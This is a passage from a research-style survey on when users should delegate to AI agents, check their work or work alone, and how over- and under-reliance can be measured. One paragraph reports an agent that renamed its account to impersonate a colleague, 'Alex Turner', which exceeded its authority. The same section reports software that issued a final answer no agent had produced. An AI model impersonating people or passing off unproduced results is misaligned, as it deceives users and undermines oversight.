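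The employee can measure everything in minutes of her own time. A correct report is worth 60 minutes to her, and an unnoticed mistake leads to 60 minutes of correspondence for her with the finance department. Writing the report herself takes 30 minutes. Checking the agent's draft takes 5 minutes and catches 80% of failures.

| Option | Expected value | For the employee, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
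| Do it alone | *V* − *H* | 30 |
| Hand over and check | *pV* − *C* + (1 − *p*)[*d*(*V* − *H*) − (1 − *d*)*L*] | 48*p* + 7 |
| Hand over unchecked | *pV* − (1 − *p*)*L* | 120*p* − 60 |

The formula for checking subtracts *C* in every case. If the agent succeeds, she gets *V*. If it fails and she notices, she does the report herself, which is worth *V* − *H*. If it fails and she doesn't notice, she loses *L*.

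She should write the report herself if the agent's reliability, *p*, is below about 0.48, delegate and check if it is between 0.48 and about 0.93, and delegate without checking if it is higher. Delegating and checking is better than working alone when 48*p* + 7 is more than 30, or *p* is above 23/48. Delegating without checking is better still when 120*p* − 60 is more than 48*p* + 7, or *p* is above 67/72.

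Catching a failure replaces a loss of *L* with a gain of *V* − *H*, so each catch is worth *V* + *L* − *H*, or 90 minutes. Checking is worthwhile when (1 − *p*) × *d* × (*V* + *L* − *H*) is more than *C*, which sets the upper boundary. With an agent that is right 90% of the time, a check saves 7.2 minutes on average, more than the 5 minutes it takes. With one that is right 95% of the time, it saves only 3.6 minutes, so checking is not worthwhile.

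Over-reliance and under-reliance are departures from these zones. A user over-relies when she hands over a task she should do alone or skips a check worth making. She under-relies when she does a task she should hand over or checks work that is reliable enough to use unchecked. The table gives the value of each choice at three levels of reliability.

| Task reliability | Do it alone | Hand over and check | Hand over unchecked |
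|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 30.0 (best) | 21.4 (over-reliance) | −24.0 (over-reliance) |
| 0.70 | 30.0 (under-reliance) | 40.6 (best) | 24.0 (over-reliance) |
| 0.97 | 30.0 (under-reliance) | 53.6 (under-reliance) | 56.4 (best) |

Mistakes with the same label can waste very different amounts of time. At a reliability of 0.97, the employee loses about 3 minutes by checking needlessly and 26 by refusing to use the agent. Guo and colleagues object to the usual definition partly because a measure that only sorts decisions into right and wrong treats a close call like a serious misjudgement. The colleague who signed blindly after his five-country trip made a serious misjudgement, if he stood to gain and lose the same amounts of time as the employee. At a reliability of 0.5, signing blindly had an expected value of 0 minutes, against 31 for checking the draft.

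The rule rests on several simplifying assumptions, each of which a researcher can relax. If the employee makes mistakes in 10% of the reports she writes herself, working alone is worth 18 minutes instead of 30, and the lower boundary falls from 0.48 to 0.36. Checks can also raise false alarms. If she rejects 10% of correct drafts and rewrites them, the range in which checking is the best choice narrows to between 0.51 and 0.89. Actions she cannot undo, such as the e-mail to the hotel, also lower *d* unless she reviews them beforehand, because a later check comes too late to correct them.

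### How the zones move

The boundaries depend on the person and the task as well as the agent. Each row below changes one of the employee's figures and keeps the rest the same.

| Situation | Do it alone below | Hand over and check | Hand over unchecked above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.48 | 0.48 to 0.93 | 0.93 |
| An unnoticed mistake costs 300 minutes | 0.74 | 0.74 to 0.98 | 0.98 |
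| An unnoticed mistake costs nothing further (*L* = 0) | 0.31 | 0.31 to 0.79 | 0.79 |
| A check takes 15 minutes | 0.69 | 0.69 to 0.79 | 0.79 |
| A check takes 20 minutes | 0.75 | Never | 0.75 |
| A check catches 40% of failures | 0.70 | 0.70 to 0.86 | 0.86 |

Higher stakes raise both boundaries. If the agent is right 95% of the time, the employee can sign its drafts unread at the original stakes but should check them if a mistake wastes 300 minutes.

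Longer checks narrow, from both ends, the middle range of agent reliability where delegating and checking is the best choice. Once a check takes more than 18 minutes, checking is never the best choice, and the employee should switch directly from writing her own reports to signing the agent's without reading them when its reliability passes 0.75. Checks that catch few mistakes also narrow the range. People who are poor at spotting an agent's mistakes should not respond by checking more often, because much of that time is wasted. They do better to work alone if the agent is moderately reliable, and to accept its work unchecked if it is very reliable.

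### How often to look while the agent works

The three options treat checking as a single act at the end, but a user can check on an agent at any time while it runs. Automation research has long called people who check too rarely complacent. Merritt and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, note that definitions vary but generally require that an operator monitors less often than some normative rate and that performance fails as a result. Yet researchers have often counted operators as complacent simply because they missed an error or noticed it too slowly.

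Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed error alone cannot show complacency. An operator with several jobs has to look away from each some of the time, so even one who divides attention perfectly will miss things. To call someone complacent, a researcher must work out how often that person should have looked and show that they looked less often. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article from an aviation consultancy, quotes their warning that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be poor system design.

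An agent with a long run of steps makes it possible to calculate such a rate. Suppose each look costs the employee 1 minute and reveals any mistake so far. The agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps, and every later step that builds on the mistake adds 5 minutes of repairs. If she looks after every *k* steps, a mistake will on average spoil (*k* − 1)/2 further steps before she sees it. Her expected cost per step, in minutes, is then:

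1/*k* + 0.01 × 5 × (*k* − 1)/2

The time lost per step is lowest when *k* is about 6. It is 0.29 minutes when the user checks every sixth step, compared with 1 minute when she checks every step and 0.53 when she checks every twentieth. Even on the best schedule, a mistake can go unnoticed for five steps, so a researcher could not conclude from that delay that the user was complacent. If the agent became four times as reliable, the best interval would double to about 13 steps. Checking half as often would then be a correct adjustment, although it might look like declining vigilance in a log. Irreversible actions need a check beforehand, whatever the schedule.

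Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, applied this kind of reasoning to earlier data. Participants in a flight simulation had several tasks, one of them automated. Bagheri and Jamieson calculated how efficient each way of dividing attention was and compared what participants did with the most efficient way. Participants whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than others, which seems to suggest complacency. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made it worse, so they may have been learning how to divide their attention.

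In Bagheri and Jamieson's model, the optimal way to monitor did not depend on how reliable the automation was, but in the expense example a more reliable agent needs fewer checks. The best monitoring rate depends on the costs a researcher assumes in the model, so two researchers can agree about everything an operator did and still disagree about whether the operator was complacent. If they state those costs, readers can at least see why they disagree.

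### When the worker's best choice is not the employer's

The employee's figures cover what she herself gains and loses, but her company also gains or loses from her decision. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this conflict mathematically in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. In their model, a worker chooses how likely she is to delegate a task and how much effort to put into verifying the result. More effort catches more of the AI's errors, with diminishing returns, and she redoes the task if she finds one. She picks the combination that is best for her, given her benefit from success, her loss from failure and the effort involved. If she never fails when she does the task herself and has only one kind of check available, the model reduces to the three-option rule.

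The institution has its own benefit and loss, and it bears some fraction of the cost of the worker's effort. Huang and colleagues define "worker quality" as the value the institution gets when the worker does what is best for herself. The term can mislead, since this value depends on her incentives as well as her skill.

Huang and colleagues prove that workers fall into the same three groups as in the simpler rule, and that the changes between groups are abrupt. A worker's expected payoff changes linearly with her probability of delegating, so she does best by either always or never delegating. Two workers of almost equal ability may therefore rationally make opposite choices, and a researcher comparing them might wrongly suspect one of bias. The abruptness comes partly from the model's assumptions. When the researchers add a cost that grows faster than the amount of delegation, some workers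 delegate part of the time and the change becomes smoother.

Their illustrative figures show how a rational worker, with no bias or false belief about the AI, can make things worse for her institution by delegating. The worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. Success is worth 8 to the worker and failure −6, while for the institution the values are 14 and −12. The effort of doing a task herself subtracts 2.5 from its value to her and 30% of that from its value to the institution. Her checks catch too little to be worth making. Working alone is therefore worth 2.0 to her and unchecked delegation 3.1, so she delegates. The institution's value falls from 6.75 to 4.9, below the 6.4 that the example requires of an acceptable worker. If a worker is good enough at checking, the institution gains when she delegates.

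A better AI can widen this conflict. Huang and colleagues find that it leads more workers who are bad at checking to delegate when the institution would be better off if they did not. Something similar can happen with the employee and her expense report, even though her checks catch 80% of failures. Suppose her company values a correct report at 60 minutes, as she does, and counts her time in full, but loses 600 minutes to an unnoticed mistake. When the agent is right 92% of the time, she checks its drafts and the company's expected value is 42.5 minutes. When the agent improves to 94%, checking is no longer worth her time, so she stops. The company's expected value then falls to 20.4 minutes, less than the 30 it would get if she wrote the report herself.

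At 94%, then, her reliance is appropriate by her own costs and excessive by the company's. No calculation can settle whose costs should count. The company's costs seem the natural choice when she acts for it, but an employer may care too little about a worker's time. If the company put no value on her time, any use of the agent would count as over-reliance, because the rule assumes she makes no mistakes on her own. Others can also have a stake, such as a client whose private details are on a receipt. Researchers should therefore state whose gains and losses they used, and they can report the result for each party where interests conflict.

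### What users can know

One objection is that it is unfair to judge an employee by a rule that uses *p*, *d* and *L*, because no employee knows these values and users act on perceptions. Ibrahim and colleagues draw on earlier work in which reliance depends on how correct people think the AI is, how correct they think they are, and what they think is at stake. They add that people have limited time and attention, and may accept an output without checking it when checking demands more than they can manage.

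To apply the rule, the employee only needs to know which zone the agent's reliability falls in, not its exact value, and the middle zone is wide. If she thinks the agent gets about three reports in four right, she should check its drafts, and this would still be the best choice if the true figure were 0.55 or 0.90. Mistakes near a boundary also waste little time. At a reliability of 0.90, skipping the check loses her 2.2 minutes on average. The rule also accounts for a lack of time, because the burden of a check includes whatever else she could have done with those minutes. When she has urgent work, signing an unread draft may therefore be the right decision.

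A researcher can separate a user's belief from the decision even when the belief is badly wrong. Guo and colleagues criticise the usual definition for confusing the two. Suppose the employee thinks the agent is right 97% of the time, when the true figure is 70%, and signs a draft unread. Her decision is correct given her belief, but her estimate is wrong. If she knows the true figure and still signs the draft unread, the decision itself is wrong. A researcher can tell these cases apart by asking her beforehand how often the agent is right, but would also need to know what evidence she had, because she could hardly have made a better estimate if the agent's supplier had told her 97%.

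Researchers can measure some of these quantities even if users cannot. Huang and colleagues calculated them for one clinician using an existing set of chest X-ray readings, which included diagnoses and times with and without an AI's help. A reading counted as a success only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. Across 38 cases, the clinician alone succeeded in 44.7%, the AI alone in 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI in 39.5%. The clinician took about a third less time per case with the AI. Under the model, these success rates imply that the clinician caught only 9.3% of the AI's errors.

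That last estimate is fragile because the difference between 36.8% and 39.5% of 38 cases is a single case. With one fewer success, the estimate would have been zero. Huang and colleagues also inferred what success was worth to the clinician by assuming that the clinician already put the best amount of effort into checking, so that value cannot be used to judge whether the amount of checking was appropriate. They present the exercise as an illustration, not a test of the model. It does show which data a researcher would need: accuracy and time for the person alone, accuracy for the AI alone, and accuracy and time for the two together. The stakes must be determined separately. In an experiment, the researcher can set them by paying participants for correct results and charging them for mistakes and time. In a workplace, it is safer to calculate the zones for a range of plausible stakes and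 label choices as over-reliance only if they are excessive across the whole range.

The objection is harder to answer for new tasks and rare disasters. When an agent is unfamiliar, checking its work also teaches the user how reliable it is. The rule omits this benefit because it applies to one task at a time, so early checks are worth more than the formula implies. For rare disasters, the failure rate below which the user should stop checking may be too low to confirm from experience. If the employee lost 10,000 minutes to each unnoticed mistake, she should stop checking only if the agent failed less than once in about 1,600 reports. At that rate and one report a month, she would wait more than 130 years on average to see a failure, so she would have to depend on someone else's estimate of the agent's reliability.

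## Estimating how reliable the agent is on each task

The rule for choosing between the three options depends on the agent's reliability on the task, *p*. To estimate *p*, a researcher defines what counts as acceptable completion, groups similar tasks, runs the agent many times on each group, and reports each group's success rate with its uncertainty.

### Deciding what counts as acceptable

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes READY, a framework for deciding whether an organisation can rely on an agent for a particular workflow. The framework measures several aspects of each run, and a rule chosen beforehand sets which of them a run must satisfy to count as a success. In the paper's main example, agents audit patient records and answer questions such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The rule might require only the right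 verdict, or it might also require that the agent followed the proper procedure. The same runs can give a lower *p* under the stricter rule.

An expense report with some lines wrong is still a wrong report, so an estimate of *p* should use the share of acceptable results rather than a partial score. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave AI models tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and scored them on the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee. The two leading models met 65% of these criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work, so the share of acceptable results was zero.

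Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested agents on 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design and data analysis. They found that work could satisfy a checklist and still fall short of professional standards, so graders instead compared it with a professional's version and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it. The graders agreed more than 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence of a shared standard because the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Two graders who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree 95% of the time. A more informative figure would be how often graders agree about work that at least one of them accepted.

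Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, distinguish completing a task, completing it within the rules, and stopping safely. They describe an agent that had to get information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for a reply until the run ended. Renaming the account exceeded its authority, so the agent would have broken the rules even if it had obtained the information. Safe stops also need a separate count because they differ from unnoticed mistakes. If an agent stops because it cannot find the hotel invoice, the employee has no finished report, but she knows this without checking and avoids the loss an unnoticed mistake would cause.

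The test should also use the same software, tools and settings that users have, because testing the language model alone would miss failures that arise in the rest of the system. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter shut down the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced.

### How many runs are enough

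Suppose the agent prepares 20 different expense reports and 16 are acceptable. The estimate of *p* is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.94 by the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses binomial probabilities directly. If the true reliability were 0.56, the agent would produce 16 or more acceptable reports about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.94, the agent would produce 16 or fewer about as often.

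With the employee's original figures, 20 runs are nearly enough. Delegating with a check is the best choice when the agent's reliability is between 0.48 and 0.93, which covers almost the whole interval. But if she loses 300 minutes to an unnoticed mistake, the boundary between working alone and delegating with a check is 0.74, well inside the interval.

| If the true reliability is | Value of doing it alone, in minutes | Value of handing over and checking | Better choice |
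|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 30.0 | 12.8 | Do it alone |
| 0.80 | 30.0 | 35.8 | Hand over and check |
| 0.94 | 30.0 | 49.2 | Hand over and check |

At these stakes, a researcher could not tell whether an employee who refuses to use the agent is under-relying. With 240 successes in 300 runs, the estimate would still be 0.80, but the interval would run from about 0.75 to 0.84, and refusing would be under-reliance at every value in it.

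The calculation assumes 20 separate reports. If the researcher instead ran the agent four times on each of five reports, it might succeed every time on four of them and fail every time on the fifth. That is also 16 successes in 20 runs, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would do on a sixth report. Chatrath and colleagues do not count repeated runs of one case as new cases. If each report counts once, four successes in five reports give an interval from 0.28 to 0.99.

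Grouping the reports differently can also change the conclusion. Suppose 12 of the 20 reports covered domestic trips and all 12 were acceptable, but only 4 of the 8 on foreign trips were. The average of 0.80 describes neither group. The employee knows where she went before she hands over the report, so a researcher should estimate reliability separately for each kind of trip. But smaller groups give wider intervals, and 4 successes in 8 are consistent with any reliability from 0.16 to 0.84. It makes sense to split a group only when users can recognise the difference and it probably affects the agent's performance, and then to run more tests in each part.

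### Average success and success every time

Repeated runs of the same task show how consistent the agent is. Pass^*k* is the probability that the agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at a task. If the agent has an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt at every report, pass^4 is 41% (0.8^4). If it always succeeds on four reports in five and always fails on the other, pass^4 is 80%, although the average success rate is still 80%.

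Kryukov and Petrov (2026) report results on programming tasks in Rails, a framework for building websites. The model Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%) and solved 20 of 21 tasks at least once (95%). If each task had three runs, the unsolved task accounts for three of the five failures, and the other two were on one or two other tasks. The model would then have solved 18 or 19 of the 21 tasks every time (86% or 90%).

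The average success rate is the right figure for a single handover when the user cannot tell which reports will fail. Success on every run matters more to someone who gives an agent the same job each week and would be badly harmed by a single failure. "Solved at least once" is useful only if someone can recognise the successful attempt, which a user cannot do if they sign drafts without reading them.

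### The agent alone and the agent with its user

The *p* in the rule is the agent's success rate before the user checks its work. For example, when the agent gets 80% of reports right, the employee's checking raises that to 96% of the reports she submits. A researcher who used 0.96 for *p* would wrongly conclude that the employee could stop checking, because 0.96 is above the boundary of 0.93.

Chatrath and colleagues estimated both kinds of success for 16 agent systems on 750 clinical-audit cases. Each agent gave a verdict and stated how confident it was. Verdicts above a confidence threshold went through automatically, and the rest would go to a clinician. If *c* is the share accepted without review, *a* the agent's accuracy on that share, and *h* the reviewers' accuracy on the others, the accuracy of the whole arrangement is:

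*ca* + (1 − *c*)*h*

No clinicians took part, so the researchers assumed that *h* was 90%. They chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To meet the target, the lower end of the estimate's 95% confidence range had to reach 76%. Two systems with almost equal accuracy needed very different amounts of review:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the agent alone | 72.5% | 72.8% |
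| Verdicts sent for review | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Accuracy on verdicts accepted without review (from the formula) | 84% | 78% |
| Accuracy with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that would still meet the target | 67.7% | 80.5% |

Sonnet 5's stated confidence predicted its mistakes better than GPT-5.4's predicted its own. In a random pair of one right and one wrong verdict, the right one has the higher confidence 68% of the time for Sonnet 5 and 60% for GPT-5.4, counting ties as half. Reviewing 30% of an agent's work may therefore be enough with one system and too little with another of equal average accuracy. When an agent states its confidence, researchers should estimate *p* at each confidence level.

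The direction of the difference between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 is more reliable than the exact review percentages. Both systems overshot the target, partly because each agent used a limited set of confidence values, which limited the available thresholds. In another pair with equal accuracy, the system with the better confidence signal needed more review (61.9% against 33.9%) because its nearest usable threshold overshot by 11 points. Overshooting cannot explain why Sonnet 5 needed less review than GPT-5.4, because Sonnet 5 also reached a higher accuracy. GLM-5.2 missed the target because the lower limit on its estimated accuracy with review was 72.5%, although the estimate itself was 76.2%.

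Checks at the end of a task are easy to study because they leave the agent's work unchanged, so a researcher can apply many checking rules to the same saved runs. Help during the task is harder to study because it changes what the agent does afterwards. If the employee corrects the exchange rate at step 10, the researcher has to run the task again with her, or with a realistic simulation of her, to find out how well it goes.

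### Why a benchmark score is a poor substitute

Published benchmark scores are quicker to get than results from these tests, but they cannot always replace them. Some scores are not probabilities. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines many benchmarks into one number, and a score of 166 cannot be compared with a boundary of 0.93. An overall score can also hide differences between kinds of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but Fable 5.1 leads 167 to 164 on software engineering.

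Later versions of the same two models roughly tie on the index but differ on real work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's own tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. Neither model met the employee standard on any task. Someone who plans to correct a draft might have less to repair with Fable 5.2, but the scores do not show that either model could do the work unchecked.

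Hong and colleagues give several reasons for the gap between benchmarks and work. Designers often build benchmarks to compare new models with older ones, not with people, and choose tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models specifically to score well on benchmarks. Benchmarks also vary in quality. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks, verified one, judged three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

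Results on tests built from professional work do not automatically transfer to other tasks either. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, but it ranked below Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks. Hong and colleagues also removed one of the easier tasks from Epoch's set, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. A score of zero on the remaining tasks therefore understates how much of Epoch's work a model can do. A benchmark can suggest which agents to test, but *p* has to be estimated from tasks like those the users delegate.

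### How quickly reliability figures date

In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index acceptably. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Some of the increase to 15.8% may have come from the Center for AI Safety's upgrades to the software around the models, but it makes no difference to a user which part of the system improved.

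These percentages show how much a figure can change in 13 months. They do not give the chance that an agent will complete a freelancer's next job, because Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves dealing with people, physical labour, or a long wait before anyone can judge the result. Suppose a researcher measures an agent's reliability on expense reports at 0.90, and an update raises it to 0.95 before the study of users begins. If the researcher still uses the old figure, an employee who signs drafts without reading them would count as over-relying, even though she is now making the best choice.

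Users' own estimates go out of date too. Someone who tried an agent a year ago, found it useless and has worked alone since may be under-relying on it because of an outdated belief rather than poor judgment. Researchers can ask participants when they last used the agent and which version they used.

Under Chatrath and colleagues' scheme, a researcher who changes only the target or the assumed cost of review can recalculate from existing results. If the definition of success changes, the researcher has to rescore the runs, which is possible only if the saved records contain everything the new definition needs. If the agent, its tools, its surroundings or the kind of task changes materially, the researcher has to run the agent again.

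### What usage logs leave out

Companies that already use an agent have records of thousands of real tasks, which are cheaper than tests and always current. But the logs contain only the tasks that users chose to hand over. Suppose the employee's company produces 100 expense reports a month:

| Kind of trip | Reports | Handed to the agent | Agent's reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 60 | 55 | 0.95 |
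| Foreign | 40 | 5 | 0.40 |

The agent would get 73% of all 100 reports right, but it gets about 90% of the 60 delegated reports in the log right. The people who wrote their own foreign reports chose well, because at the agent's reliability of 0.40 on those reports, delegating and checking is worth 26 minutes and working alone is worth 30. If a researcher applied the 90% to everyone, these people would each seem to waste 20 minutes by not delegating. The better users are at choosing what to delegate, the more the logged success rate overstates the agent's reliability on the rest. The bias can run the other way if people do the easy reports themselves and delegate the ones they dread.

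The READY results show the same effect. Sonnet 5 was right on 72.5% of cases overall but on about 84% of those it was confident enough to pass without review. Chatrath and colleagues warn that the cases sent to reviewers may be harder than average, so reviewers' accuracy on them could be lower than on a random sample.

Failures that nobody notices also look like successes in the logs. If the agent is right 80% of the time and users catch 80% of its failures, the log will show corrections in 16% of tasks, and the estimated reliability will be 0.84. If users never check, the estimate will be 1.00. The agent will therefore appear most reliable among the users who check it least.

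Separate estimates for domestic and foreign trips would remove much of the selection bias in this example. Some would remain, because an employee may keep a report for reasons the log does not record, such as a pile of faded receipts. The researcher can address this more directly by drawing a random sample of all reports, including those that users kept, having the agent prepare them in the background, and grading the results without submitting them. The agent must not e-mail a real hotel during such a test, so the researcher has to simulate the hotel's reply, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how realistic that simulation is.

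## Scoring delegation decisions against the agent's reliability

A researcher who has estimated the agent's reliability on each kind of task can score a user's delegation choices across a set of tasks. A user can score poorly either because they rely on the agent too often or too rarely, or because they rely on it about as often as they should but for the wrong tasks. Guo and colleagues developed a way to measure the loss from each cause separately for people who take advice from an AI.

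### How often people follow the AI, and in which cases

Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the final decision follows the AI. When the same person gives the first answer and makes the final choice, this is the switch fraction. They compare the person with an imaginary rational decision-maker, who sees the case and both answers, knows how often each side is right in such cases, and picks one of the two answers. The comparison needs four quantities:

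- The rational baseline, *R*₀, is the expected payoff of the better simple policy, either always following the AI or always keeping the person's own answer.
- The rational benchmark, *R*, is the expected payoff of choosing the better answer case by case.
- The mis-reliant benchmark, *R*ᵐ, is the best expected payoff at the person's actual reliance level. The rational decision-maker must follow the AI as often as the person did, but does so where the AI has the greatest advantage.
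- Behavioural performance, *B*, is the payoff the person achieved.

Two formulas then divide up the gap between *R* and *B*:

- Reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)
- Discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

The participant who judged 100 expense claims followed the AI in 18 of their 40 disagreements, a reliance level of 45%. She and the AI were both right on another 50 claims. Suppose 27 of the disagreements were about travel, where the AI was right 24 times, and 13 were about meals, where it was right once.

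| Quantity | Calculation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Always follow the AI: 50 + 25 | 75 |
| Benchmark | Follow the AI on travel and herself on meals: 50 + 24 + 12 | 86 |
| Mis-reliant benchmark | Follow the AI on 18 travel claims and herself on the rest: 50 + 16 + 1 + 12 | 79 |
| Behavioural performance | What she did: 50 + 15 + 12 | 77 |

The rational decision-maker follows the AI in 27 of the 40 disagreements, or 68%, so the participant under-relied. She fell nine answers short of the benchmark. She lost seven of those answers by following the AI too rarely and two by following it on the wrong claims. Dividing each number by the 11 answers between baseline and benchmark gives a reliance loss of 0.64 and a discrimination loss of 0.18.

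### Over-reliance that cost little

Guo and colleagues applied the method to a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as they were. Participants saw its answers with no explanation or with one of three kinds. People using the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not measurably improve their results. Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance, because explanations helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

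The reanalysis confirmed that people over-relied on the AI in all four conditions, but this accounted for very little of their loss, since the mis-reliant benchmark was almost as high as the rational one. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, because people accepted the AI's answers on the wrong questions. Following the AI less often, without getting better at telling which answers to reject, would have gained them little.

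The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much the imaginary decision-maker knows. In their main calculation, Guo and colleagues treated the experiment's own data as the true probabilities. Where a combination of question and answers occurs only once, the decision-maker therefore knows which answer turned out to be right, which no participant could have known. This makes the benchmark too high, and the method again grades people by outcome. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a lower bound for the benchmark. Discrimination was still the main source of loss, so that finding is firmer than any exact figure for the size of the loss.

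The method can also show that an experiment had little to measure. In a study of deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that choosing perfectly when to follow it would have done barely better than always following it. A third reanalysis, of predictions about whether defendants would be re-arrested, adds to the evidence on asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Participants who did this had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw the AI's prediction at once.

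### Regret over a set of tasks

Guo and colleagues' framework does not cover the three options a delegating user has, but a researcher can extend it by replacing the payoff of each answer with the expected value of each option. Regret is then the natural unit, defined as the expected value of the best option for a task minus that of the option the user chose.

Suppose the employee has three jobs to do, and the agent's reliability is 0.30 on a tax refund claim, 0.80 on an expense report and 0.97 on a room booking. For simplicity, all three jobs have the same stakes and time requirements as the original expense report, so the rule for the three options gives their values in minutes.

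| Task | Reliability | Do it alone | Hand over and check | Hand over unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax refund claim | 0.30 | 30.0 (best) | 21.4 | −24.0 |
| Expense report | 0.80 | 30.0 | 45.4 (best) | 36.0 |
| Room booking | 0.97 | 30.0 | 53.6 | 56.4 (best) |

The best three choices are worth 131.8 minutes in total. A choice adds to over-reliance regret if it relies on the agent more than the best option does, and to under-reliance regret if it relies on the agent less.

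| What the user does | Total value | Over-reliance regret | Under-reliance regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the best choice each time | 131.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Hands over and checks all three | 120.4 | 8.6 | 2.8 |
| Does all three alone | 90.0 | 0 | 41.8 |
| Hands over all three unchecked | 68.4 | 63.4 | 0 |
| Hands over the claim and report unchecked, books the room alone | 42.0 | 63.4 | 26.4 |

The user in the last row delegates two of the three tasks, as many as someone who makes the best choices, but gets less than a third of the value. A researcher who recorded only how often people delegate could not tell these two users apart. Adding up the regret from each task avoids this problem, because over-reliance on one task cannot cancel under-reliance on another.

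Reliance loss and discrimination loss also apply here, but with three options the researcher has to decide what counts as the reliance level. One choice is the mix of options the user picked. The user in the last row did one task alone and handed over two unchecked. The best use of that mix is to do the tax claim alone and hand over the other two, which is worth 122.4 minutes. Of her 89.8 minutes of regret, 9.4 then come from the mix (reliance loss) and 80.4 from applying it to the wrong tasks (discrimination loss). If the researcher counts only whether she handed each task over, her reliance level is correct and all 89.8 minutes are discrimination loss.

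Anyone who makes the same choice for every task has a discrimination loss of zero, because there is only one way to apply a single option to everything. A loss of zero therefore does not prove good judgement. The same is true in the original framework for someone who always follows the AI. Researchers should look at discrimination loss only for people who varied their choices.

Dividing by *R* − *R*₀, as Guo and colleagues do, can also mislead here, because the best single policy, checking everything, is only 11.4 minutes worse than the best choices. Dividing by 11.4 turns the last user's 89.8 minutes into a loss of nearly 8. Minutes or money are easier to interpret, and they also show that checking everything is a good policy for someone who knows little about the agent. Errors in the reliability estimates carry over into the regret figures, so a researcher should recalculate regret across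 each estimate's range of uncertainty.

### Asking users how likely the agent is to succeed

Regret measures how much a user's choices lost but not why. The user may have misjudged the agent, or judged it correctly and still chosen badly. Huang and colleagues separate these possibilities in their model, where workers choose based on what they believe the success rate to be, and the true rate determines the quality of the result. To separate them in a study, a researcher can ask each user, before she decides, to estimate the chance from 0 to 100% that the agent will complete the task acceptably.

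The wording should refer to the agent's work before any check by the user, and to the finished task rather than to individual steps. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a study of agents' own forecasts, argues that only the final outcome gives a clear standard, because several actions may be acceptable at any one step.

A calibration curve shows whether forecasts match results on average. The researcher groups forecasts by the stated probability and plots each group's success rate. If users give the agent an 80% chance of success on certain tasks and it succeeds on 60% of them, the users are overconfident in it at that level. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) plotted such curves for people who had read a language model's answers to multiple-choice questions, and found that these readers generally overestimated the answers' accuracy.

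The Brier score, introduced in 1950, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability of success and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) across all tasks. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains that people can expect their best score when they state what they really believe.

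Good calibration alone is not enough for choosing between tasks. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes knowing the average error rate from knowing which cases are wrong. Someone who gives the agent a 69% chance on each of the three jobs is perfectly calibrated, because 0.69 is its average reliability, but she cannot tell the tax claim from the room booking. A method that Murphy published in 1973, which *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses to assess AI forecasts, splits the score to show the difference:

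Brier score = uncertainty + miscalibration − resolution

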